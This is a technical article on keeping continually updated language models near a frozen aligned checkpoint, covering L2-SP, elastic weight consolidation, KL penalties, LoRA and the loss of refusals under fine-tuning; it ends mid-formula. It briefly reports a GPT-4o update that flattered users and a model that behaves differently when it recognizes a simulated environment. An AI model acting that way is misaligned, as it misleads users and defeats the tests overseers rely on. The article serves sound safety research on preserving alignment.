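# Regularizing continual updates toward a frozen aligned reference model

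## Aligned reference models and why updates are held near them

Regularization toward an aligned reference model is a way to keep training a language model without losing the behaviour its developers have already given it. The developers save a copy of the model once they are satisfied with how it behaves. In every later round of training, they add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from that copy. The idea draws on continual learning, the study of how neural networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones, and on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgements of its answers and routinely includes such a penalty.

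### Checkpoints, tests and updates

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. The small models that researchers often use for experiments have about eight billion weights. Pretraining sets the weights by making the model predict enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers or harmful requests with refusals. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one moment, so reloading it restores that model exactly.

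In practice, a checkpoint counts as "aligned" if it passed certain tests. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) calls a model safety-aligned if its output is safe, by the developer's policies or by human feedback, for every prompt in a curated set of dangerous or delicate requests. Companies' release checks are similar but broader. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists benchmark evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations that can block a release, and trials with a small number of users. A checkpoint that passes such checks can serve as the aligned reference model, or "the reference".

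Owners usually update their deployed models to add knowledge or skills, or to make them better suited to a particular job. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. The coding model Composer was updated much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes retraining it on its users' reactions and re-releasing it as often as every five hours. Each round began with billions of tokens from user interactions with the current checkpoint. The team turned these into reward signals, adjusted all the weights, tested for regressions and, if the results were good, deployed the new checkpoint and began again. One such complete round is an update cycle.

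### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new data lowers the model's error on that data, but nothing in the procedure protects the model's earlier abilities. The old examples are no longer in the training data, so steps that increase the error on them go uncorrected. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the mismatch between current and past data: the more consecutive steps a model takes on the current data, the less likely those steps are to suit the past data as well. The resulting loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers have worked on it for more than thirty years.

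Refusals can be lost in the same way. Alssum and colleagues treat safety training as the first task and any later training as the second, and the second can cause this loss even if it contains nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples, and its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model answers rather than refuses) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

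That fine-tuning was fairly aggressive. All the weights were free to change, the training made five passes over the data, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, also fell, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained the same model on 3,000 harmless examples with a lower learning rate (smaller steps) and fewer passes. Attack success rose from 3.2% to 9.8% on a different set of harmful requests. Safety declined in both experiments, but how much it declines probably depends a good deal on how the training is done, so the larger figure should not be taken as typical of fine-tuning.

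### The objective and what it leaves open

The remedy changes what training minimizes. In place of the error on the new task alone, it minimizes

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ_ref)

θ is the current weights, θ_ref is the reference model's weights, and L_task is the error on the new data. D is a distance that is zero at the reference and positive when the model differs from it in whatever D measures. The penalty strength λ (many papers write β) sets how much weight this distance gets relative to the error on the new task. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and at a very large λ the model hardly learns anything. A developer has to choose the distance measure, the prompts to measure it on, the reference, and λ.

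The distance can be measured in the model's weights, in its output probabilities, or in an intermediate quantity. Alssum and colleagues define one penalty on changes in the weights and another on changes in the last hidden state, the internal vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Riemer and colleagues penalize changes in the output probabilities.

These options are hard to compare fairly because the same λ constrains the model by different amounts under different distances. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) tested an output penalty, a weight penalty and a penalty on the raw scores behind the output probabilities while training a model to generate images in a given style. The model learned the style best with the output penalty. But the weight and raw-score penalties changed the weights by different amounts from the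 rest, so the paper does not treat this as a proper ranking.

A penalty on changes in a model's outputs requires prompts, because the model produces outputs only in response to them. Riemer and colleagues average their penalty over the new task's prompts, which are already at hand. A model learning to simplify articles is therefore penalized for changes in how it handles articles, but it remains an open question whether this affects how it responds to harmful requests. A simple penalty on weights avoids this question because it needs no prompts.

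Within a single update, the obvious reference is the model as it was before training. From the second cycle on, the candidates include the original aligned copy (a fixed reference) and the model that the last cycle produced (a rolling reference). The standard continual-learning objective, as Bach and colleagues write it, penalizes distance from the previous model. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a tool that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, states that the tool uses the model's state before training begins if the user supplies no reference. A team that keeps this default cycle after cycle also has a rolling reference, perhaps without having decided on one.

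Riemer and colleagues write that a high regularization strength β prevents both forgetting and learning, while a low β permits both.

### KL divergence

The usual distance between outputs is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL divergence is the average, weighted by P's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order of the distributions matters. Forward KL puts the reference first and averages over the reference's outputs, while reverse KL puts the current model first and averages over its outputs.

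Suppose the reference refuses a certain harmful request 99% of the time, and after an update the model refuses it 90% of the time.

Forward: 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071 nats

Reverse: 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats

Reverse KL is 0.144, about twice the forward KL of 0.071. Both look small for a model that has become ten times as likely to give harmful answers. They differ because reverse KL weights those answers by how often the updated model gives them (10%), and forward KL by how often the reference did (1%). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains more generally that reverse KL is large when the new model puts a lot of probability where the reference put little. RLHF usually uses reverse KL, mostly to stop a model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well.

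A real model has far more than two possible replies, too many to sum over, so the trainer estimates the reverse KL from samples. The model in training writes replies, both models assign probabilities to them, and the trainer averages the difference between the two log-probabilities. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can't be smaller than the two-outcome figure, because grouping replies as "refuses" or "answers" can only hide differences between the models.

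### LoRA and the cost of keeping a reference

All this requires running the reference alongside the model during training. For ordinary fine-tuning, Riemer and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the computation by 1.5 and requires a second full copy of the model in memory.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes most of the memory needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can learn a correction B·A, where B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Together, B and A hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, the share is typically 0.1% to 1%, and the saved set of added matrices, called an adapter, takes up a few megabytes. The documentation for Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, says that LoRA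 reduces the memory needed to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B from about 119 GiB to about 16 GiB, excluding memory for intermediate results.

With the adapter on, a layer computes W·x + B·A·x. With it off, the layer computes W·x, as the original model did, so one copy in memory serves as both the model in training and the reference. Riemer and colleagues also count the extra computation as small. That is less clear, because the reference still needs its own pass through the network. Once the first adapted layer has changed its output, every later layer receives different inputs with the adapter on and off.

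Switching the adapter off recovers the aligned reference only if the frozen weights are those of the aligned model. If a developer merges a finished adapter into the weights, switching off the next adapter recovers the model from the end of the previous cycle, not the original aligned reference.

LoRA alone is not a safeguard either. The product B·A has as many entries as W, so a small adapter can alter every weight in the matrix, and Riemer and colleagues found serious forgetting with adapters under 0.5% of the model's size. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, Llama's attack success rate was 2.4% after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000.

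### No resistance at the starting point

Training proceeds in small steps based on the gradient, which gives the direction in which the objective rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The penalty adds λ times the gradient of D. For a squared distance between weights, D = ‖θ − θ_ref‖², that gradient is 2(θ − θ_ref), which is zero at the reference. The gradient of KL divergence, in either direction, is also zero there, because KL is smooth and reaches its minimum value of zero at the reference. For small changes, the two penalties also have a similar shape. Riemer and colleagues approximate the KL penalty as a squared distance weighted by Fisher information, a measure of how strongly each weight affects the outputs.

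An update that starts from its reference therefore takes the same first step as it would without the penalty. After that, the penalty resists the update, weakly at first. In the refusal example, going from 99% to 98% produces a reverse KL of 0.004 nats, while going to 90% produces 0.144, about 37 times as much for nine times the change.

Suppose that the task loss near the reference falls by g for each unit of distance the weights move, and that the penalty at distance d is λd². The total change in loss, −g·d + λd², is lowest at d = g/(2λ). Doubling λ halves this distance, but no finite λ brings it to zero. So unless the task loss has zero slope at the reference, a penalized update moves the model somewhat, and small movements can add up over successive updates. With a rolling reference, the penalty and its gradient also reset to zero at the start of each cycle.

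### Measured behaviour and values

People who want a model to keep its values usually mean values that would also guide its behavior in untested situations. Experiments on reference penalties mostly measure refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, or broad misalignment after one to five updates. A penalty toward the reference model can at best preserve the values that model has, and developers know what those are mainly from tests.

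Pre-release tests can miss misaligned behavior, as OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o showed. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. The released model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. If OpenAI had chosen that checkpoint as a reference because of its test scores, a penalty for moving away from it would have kept later updates close to a sycophantic model.

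Test conditions can also mislead. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two. His example came from training, but the same worry applies to any test that a model can recognize.

Guo and colleagues also examined the internal activity of a model with extra safety training, whose attack success rate had risen from 0% to 59.6% after training on 100 harmless examples. On harmful prompts, the internal signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but a signal for compliance now overtook it. Copying in the final layer's activity from the aligned version restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusal. Training on ten safety examples was enough to bring attack success back to 0%. These changes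 in the refusal rate are hard to interpret as the model losing and regaining a commitment to safety, because much of what lay behind its refusals stayed in place.

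## Penalties on weights: L2-SP and elastic weight consolidation

The simplest way to keep a model near its reference is to penalize the squared distance between their weights:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ_ref,i)²

This penalty is called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". The conventional factor of ½ makes the penalty's gradient λ(θ − θ_ref). Computing the penalty requires a stored copy of the reference's weights, but no second pass through the network.

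### L2-SP and weight decay

The L2-SP penalty is nearly the same as the one used in standard weight decay, (λ/2) · Σθᵢ². Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero, which is reasonable for a network that starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning it gradually erases what the network has already learned. For example, if a weight is 0.8 in the reference and has no effect on the new task, weight decay pulls it toward zero with a gradient that starts at 0.8λ. Nothing opposes this pull, so with enough training the weight reaches zero, whereas under L2-SP it stays at 0.8.

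Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, compared weight decay with L2-SP on image classifiers. They took networks trained on ImageNet (photos of objects) or Places 365 (photos of scenes) and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. On indoor scenes, accuracy was 79.6% with weight decay and 84.2% with L2-SP. On dog breeds, it was 81.4% and 85.1%. They then restored the original output layer and tested the networks on the old task. After training on indoor scenes, accuracy on Places 365, originally 54.7%, had fallen by 24.1 points with weight decay and by 5.3 with L2-SP. L2-SP preserved more of the original accuracy even though Li and colleagues had tuned the penalty strength only for the new task.

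They also worked out where a penalized model ends up if the new task's loss is roughly quadratic. Along a direction in which that loss has curvature h, the solution is a weighted average of the new task's own optimum θ* and the reference:

θ = (h · θ* + λ · θ_ref) / (h + λ)

With λ = 1, the model moves 90% of the way to the new optimum where h is 9, but only 9% of the way where h is 0.1. L2-SP therefore allows larger changes where they matter more to the new task. But because h depends only on the new task, L2-SP allows these changes even if they destroy refusals.

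### When the pull helps the new task

It may seem odd that a pull toward old weights improved accuracy on new data. Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training Is Transfer-Suboptimal*, proved when this happens in linear regression. There the comparison is between L2-SP and ridge regression, which is the linear version of weight decay. Let w₀ be the true weights of the old task and w₁ those of the new one. In the simplest case (uncorrelated inputs, more weights than examples, vanishingly small penalties), L2-SP gives a lower expected error on the new task if and only if

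2⟨w₀, w₁⟩ > ‖w₀‖² + σ₀² · p / (p − n₀ − 1)

Here ⟨w₀, w₁⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the two tasks need similar weights. The noise in the old task's data is σ₀², p is the number of weights, and n₀ is the number of old examples. Without noise, the condition means that w₁ lies closer to w₀ than to zero, so if both vectors have length 1, the angle between them must be under 60 degrees. Noise makes the condition stricter because the old model estimates w₀ less accurately. With p = 1,000, n₀ = 499 and σ₀² = 0.1, that limit falls to about 53 degrees.

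The condition does not depend on the amount of new data or its noise. More new data can shrink the benefit of a good reference, but it cannot make a harmful reference helpful. The results of Li and colleagues loosely fit this. On a dataset of everyday objects, L2-SP beat weight decay by 2.0 points with 30 training images per category and by 1.1 points with 60.

Hedges also found that the old model with the lowest error on its own task is almost never the best one to transfer from. When the tasks are not very similar, a more strongly regularized old model transfers better. Small experiments with image networks showed a similar pattern.

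All of this concerns error on the new task. The theorem does not cover how much of its old behaviour the model keeps, and a developer who wants to preserve refusals may well accept a penalty that makes the new task harder to learn.

### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the missing information about the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Let D_A be the old data (here, the alignment data) and D_B the new data. Bayes' rule gives

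log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task. The second is the old task's posterior, which describes how probable each setting of the weights is given the old data. It contains all the information the old data provides about the weights, so anyone who had this posterior could discard the old data.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian. At the posterior's peak, which EWC takes to be the old model's weights, the gradient is zero. The first term that varies around the peak is therefore quadratic:

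log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ_ref)ᵀ F (θ − θ_ref)

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its entry for weights i and j is the average of

(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ) · (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θⱼ)

over old inputs x and over outputs y that the old model itself would give. An entry on the diagonal is thus an average squared gradient, and it is large when a small change in that one weight changes the output probabilities a lot. (Strictly, the curvature of the posterior also grows with the number of old examples. The penalty strength absorbs that factor.)

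For a model with eight billion weights, F has 64 billion billion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has eight billion. Putting the pieces together and flipping the sign gives the quantity to minimize:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_ref,i)²

L2-SP is EWC with every Fᵢ equal to 1. Suppose two weights have Fisher values of 100 and 1, and an update moves each by 0.1. The EWC penalty is (λ/2) · 100 · 0.01 = 0.5λ for the first weight and 0.005λ for the second. The L2-SP penalty is 0.005λ for both. For the same penalty, EWC lets the first weight move only a tenth as far as the second.

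One step of the derivation is shaky for aligned models. It assumes that the old weights sit at the peak of the old task's posterior. A chat model has usually gone through several stages of training with different objectives, and there is no particular reason for it to sit at the optimum of any one of them. (After several tasks there is also the matter of where to centre the penalty.)

### EWC as an approximate KL penalty

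A second route to the same penalty avoids that assumption. Start from the forward KL divergence between the reference and a model whose weights differ from it by Δθ:

KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ) = E[log p_ref − log p_θ]

where the average E runs over the reference's outputs. Now expand log p_θ around the reference:

log p_θ ≈ log p_ref + Δθᵀ ∇log p + ½ Δθᵀ (∇² log p) Δθ

The two log p_ref terms cancel. The term with the first derivative averages to zero, because the average of ∇log p under p is Σ p · (∇p / p) = ∇Σp, and probabilities always sum to 1. In the last term, the average of −∇² log p is the Fisher matrix. What remains is

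KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) gives these steps in full. EWC with the full Fisher matrix is therefore approximately λ times the forward KL divergence, averaged over the prompts the developer used to estimate F. Reverse KL has the same quadratic term. This argument doesn't assume that the reference is at an optimum, so it is the better justification for using EWC on an aligned model.

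The approximation holds only for small changes. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives it for language models with an error that grows with the cube of the distance. In the earlier example, a model that either refuses or answers computes a raw score, the log-odds of refusing, and converts it to a probability p. The Fisher information of the score is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 for a reference that refuses 99% of the time. If the refusal rate falls to 90%, the score drops from 4.60 to 2.20. The quadratic formula then estimates the forward KL at 0.028 nats, but the exact value is 0.071.

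The error grows when the reference model refuses more consistently. If the reference refuses 99.9% of the time and the updated model 90%, the formula gives 0.011 nats, while the exact figure is 0.100. When the model is almost certain, small changes to the score barely move the probability, so the Fisher value is tiny and the penalty is weak. A true KL penalty gets steeper as refusals become less likely, but EWC keeps using the Fisher value computed at the reference. This example has only two outcomes, and a real refusal involves many tokens, some of them much less certain. The weak penalty is still a concern, because EWC is supposed to protect the model's most settled behaviour.

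### How much the Fisher weighting helps

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of tasks that used the same images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a new fixed order for each task. Ordinary training quickly forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits and slightly slows new learning.

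The benefit was much smaller in the photo experiments. Li and colleagues ran a version of L2-SP with Fisher weights, which is essentially EWC. Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as with plain L2-SP, and accuracy on the old tasks dropped by only 0.4 to 0.6 points less. They attribute this to optimizing for the new task, where information about the old one is of little use. It probably also matters that recognizing dog breeds needs much the same visual features as recognizing objects in general, whereas shuffled pixels make the network relearn its early layers. A typical language model update seems more like learning dog breeds than learning shuffled pixels. If so, the digit experiments exaggerate the gain from switching from L2-SP to EWC.

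### Which data to estimate the Fisher on

The Fisher matrix is an average over prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what EWC protects. If the developer estimates it on harmful requests, weights that affect refusals get high values, while a weight that matters for honest medical advice but not for refusals gets a low value and can change freely. Teams that build on somebody else's open model often don't have the original alignment data and need to assemble a substitute.

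Computing the Fisher information for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) may not require much of the old data. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) trained small image networks on five tasks in a row, using CIFAR-10 photos. Final average accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the Fisher computed exactly on all the old data, and 84.6% with it computed exactly on 500 examples.

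Computing the Fisher exactly means summing over every output the model could give, weighted by its probability. This requires one gradient per possible output for each example, which is easy with two classes but infeasible for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position. Two alternatives need less compute. Sampling an output from the model and using its gradient gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, while using the answer in the dataset gives the empirical Fisher. In van de Ven's experiment, these reached 83.8% and 83.3% respectively. With standard errors of about 0.7 points on each figure, the ranking is suggestive at best, but all the versions were far better than no EWC.

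Sampling has a further advantage for aligned models. Suppose the alignment data contains a refusal in wording that the model would never use. Its gradient is large because the model assigns that text low probability, so a large gradient for a weight doesn't show that the weight strongly influences what the model does. The link to KL divergence holds for the true Fisher, though *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) states it and then substitutes the empirical Fisher, as much of the literature does. The two are close if the model fits the data very well. According to *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), the original EWC experiments used the true Fisher, although the paper describing them did not specify this.

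Popular software libraries use a cruder shortcut, summing the gradients of a whole batch before squaring. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3 for some weight, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of the sum is 0. van de Ven found that this version can do about as well as the empirical Fisher, but it needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did on digits. A penalty strength copied from another paper is therefore nearly meaningless unless the Fisher is computed the same way.

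Developers can even skip computing the Fisher. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) used that average in place of the Fisher in EWC and got slightly better results on image tasks than with the Fisher itself. A developer who saved the optimizer's state at the end of alignment training already has these averages.

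### What the diagonal leaves out

Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix amounts to assuming that weights affect the output independently. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights, and all four entries of their Fisher matrix are 50. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 doesn't change the output. The full formula ½ΔθᵀFΔθ correctly gives zero, but the diagonal version gives 0.5. If both weights rise by 0.1, the full formula gives 1.0 and the diagonal version still gives 0.5. With a thousand such weights, the diagonal version would underestimate the effect of raising them all equally by a factor of 1,000.

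*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) addresses this for image generators by replacing the diagonal with a matrix that captures a single dominant direction, including the correlations between weights. This matrix would be exact in the example above, but language models may well have more than one important direction.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found direct evidence that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. They trained a network to play an Atari game and added random noise to its weights. Noise shaped to spare the weights with high Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise, so the diagonal Fisher estimate does help identify which weights matter. They then restricted the noise to weights that should not have mattered according to that estimate. This did as much damage as the noise that spared the high-Fisher weights.

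### LoRA and Adam

Under LoRA, a developer could penalize either the change in the layer's weights, which is the product B·A, or the change in the trained matrices A and B. These penalties differ because doubling A and halving B moves both matrices but leaves their product, and therefore the model, unchanged.

The second option has a worse problem with EWC. LoRA normally starts with B at zero so that the adapter has no effect at first. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so it is also zero for every prompt. Fisher values estimated at that point are therefore zero for every entry of A, and the penalty doesn't constrain A. Penalizing the product avoids this, but EWC then needs a Fisher value for every weight in the full-sized layer, not just for the adapter's far fewer parameters.

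Ordinary weight decay also has a different effect when applied to A and B. It shrinks the adapter toward zero, which pulls the model toward the frozen weights. If those weights are the aligned reference, weight decay acts roughly like L2-SP.

Adam can also weaken the effect of Fisher weighting when the penalty is part of the loss. It divides each weight's gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by the root mean square of that weight's recent gradients. *FAdam* (2024) interprets those squares as an estimate of the diagonal empirical Fisher. If the two weights with Fisher values of 100 and 1 are both displaced by 0.1, and the new task has no gradient for either, the penalty's gradients are 10λ and 0.1λ. Plain gradient descent therefore pulls the first weight back 100 times as fast. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so both weights return at about the same speed.

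The minimum of the objective does not move, but fine-tuning generally stops long before reaching it. AdamW, a common variant, applies weight decay separately, after the division. A developer can treat L2-SP the same way, but this does shift the balance point, making the penalty count for more on weights where the new task has large gradients. Li and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum, so even their well-tested penalty strengths are of little help in choosing one for a language model.

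### AlignGuard-LoRA

*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) introduces AlignGuard-LoRA, which adapts the Fisher penalty to aligned language models. For each layer, the method estimates an empirical Fisher matrix and finds its eigenvectors, which are combinations of weights ordered by how sensitive the loss is to them. It treats the top eigenvectors, enough to cover about 80% of the total sensitivity, as critical to alignment. It then splits the LoRA update B·A into the part that lies along these eigenvectors, ΔW_A, and the remainder.

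The penalty on the critical part is λ_A‖F^½ ΔW_A‖², which is EWC's quadratic form with correlations within a layer included. It acts on the product, so it avoids the problem with the zero matrix. A second penalty limits the size of the remainder, and a third discourages the two parts from overlapping.

Das and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on summarization and tested it on DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts. The original model refused 91.3% of the harmful prompts. It refused 71.4% after ordinary LoRA training and 92.3% after AlignGuard-LoRA training. AlignGuard-LoRA's scores on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, were within 0.4 points of ordinary LoRA's.

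These numbers are striking, but Das and colleagues describe the result as a 50% reduction in drift, while by these figures the entire 20-point loss disappeared. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the Fisher penalty. Removing it increased drift by about 17%, and removing the overlap penalty increased drift by nearly as much, 14.8%.

The larger difficulty is that the paper describes the Fisher matrix in two different ways. The main text defines it on the loss of the new task, while an appendix describes gradients on alignment-sensitive tokens. Under the first definition, the top directions are those that matter most for summarization, and penalizing changes along them could protect refusals only if refusals depend on the same directions. Das and colleagues provide some evidence that they do, reporting that pushing the model along the top directions lowered its refusal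 rate. Anyone reusing the method still has to choose between the two definitions. Das and colleagues also acknowledge that preserving refusals is a narrow goal and that their tests could miss subtler failures, such as manipulative answers.

### Lisa's proximal term

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the L2-SP formula with a moving reference. It is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. The method alternates between a number of training steps on alignment data and a number on the customer's data. When most of the steps go to the customer's data, the model swings too far between the two, so *Lisa* adds a proximal term, (ρ/2)‖w − w_last‖², where w_last is the weights at the most recent switch. The term added about 5% to the training time of the alternating method.

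They aligned Llama-2-7B, merged the resulting adapter into the weights, and trained a second adapter on 5,000 examples of classifying the sentiment of film reviews, 10% of which they had replaced with harmful examples. They then measured the share of the model's answers to new malicious instructions that a moderation model flagged as unsafe. With 100 alignment steps for every 900 customer steps, this share was 49.0% without the proximal term, 40.9% at ρ = 1 and 36.3% at ρ = 10. Accuracy on the reviews fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%.

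For the question of holding a model near a reference, their most informative test left out the alignment data. By their account the proximal term then keeps the model near its initial aligned weights, which makes it L2-SP in effect. Averaged over several proportions of harmful data, flagged answers came to 32.5%, against 48.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 39.6% for the full method. So the plain weight penalty was the safest of the three, but accuracy fell to 87.0%, from 95.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. On grade-school maths problems it hardly let the model learn at all: accuracy was 4.2%, compared with 22.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. (EWC, which they ran as a baseline, also reduced harmful answers while blocking most of the new learning.)

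Huang and colleagues trained the safest of these models only on alignment data, and the moderation model still flagged 33.8% of its answers. The weight penalty kept the model close to the initial model, which gave unsafe answers to about a third of malicious instructions.

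## Penalties on behaviour: KL divergence and matching internal activations

Penalizing weight changes limits changes in behaviour only indirectly, because weight changes of the same size can alter a model's outputs a lot or not at all. The alternative is to penalize changes in the outputs or in the internal activations that produce them.

### Computing the penalty over a text

To compute a KL penalty, the trainer takes a prompt and a response and runs both the reference and the current model on them. One pass through each model gives its next-token probabilities at every position in the response, given the same preceding tokens. The trainer computes the KL divergence between the two distributions at each position and adds up the results. (Some implementations average over positions instead, so a penalty strength doesn't carry over from one to the other.)

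Token-level terms can be added because the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state that the reverse KL between the models' distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences when responses are sampled from the current model. For forward KL, the responses must be sampled from the reference model.

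In supervised fine-tuning, neither model writes them. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, minimize

L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + λ · D_KL(θ, θ_ref)

where L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual error in predicting the training text, and the penalty compares the two models on that same text. This means it may compare them in situations that the reference would never get into. If the reference would have refused but the training response begins with "Sure", every later comparison concerns what the reference would write after having already agreed.

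Kaczér and colleagues wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They point out that a KL penalty discourages changes in behaviour regardless of their kind, so it can also block a harmless task that requires unusual outputs. They also cite earlier work in which the penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment spread after a little training without the penalty.

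### The reinforcement-learning form and its solution

In reinforcement learning the model writes a response y, and a reward function gives it a score r(y). For a given prompt, the trainer looks for the distribution π that maximizes the average reward minus β times the reverse KL:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few steps. Since r(y) equals β · ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm:

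J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The quantity in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its actual sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*. So the best distribution is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled to sum to 1. This is usually called exponential tilting.

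Suppose the reference refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and a flawed reward gives 1 for answering and 0 for refusing. Tilting multiplies the odds of an answer, initially 1 to 99, by exp(1/β). At the optimum, the model answers 7% of the time if β is 0.5, 60% if β is 0.2 and 99.6% if β is 0.1. A fairly small change in β can determine whether the model still usually refuses. The result depends only on the reward gap divided by β, so a β that is safe for one reward function may be useless for one with a wider range of scores.

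In the exact solution, where every probability can move independently, two responses that earn the same reward keep the same relative odds as in the reference model. This is reassuring for behaviour the reward doesn't affect, but a real network uses the same weights for all its responses, so raising the probability of one can change the relative odds of others.

### Forward and reverse KL

While reverse KL mainly penalizes saying what the reference would not, forward KL mainly penalizes dropping what it would say. Consider a reference that responds to a dangerous request in one of three ways, and two updated models:

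| | Refuses and suggests a helpline | Refuses plainly | Answers | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1.62 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Model A has almost stopped mentioning the helpline, and forward KL penalizes this more than twice as heavily as reverse KL. For Model B, which refuses 90% of the time as in the earlier example, reverse KL is again larger. The gap widens for behaviour that the reference almost never shows. If the reference answers one time in a million and the updated model answers one time in ten, forward KL is 0.11 nats and reverse KL is 1.06 nats.

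But both directions of KL divergence penalize A much more than B, although A is no more likely than the reference to give a harmful answer. It measures how much the probabilities of responses change, regardless of what the responses mean. A developer who cares more about harmful answers than about the helpline has to build that priority into the penalty some other way.

The directions also have different optima. With forward KL in the objective, as Tang and Munos note, the solution is

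π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

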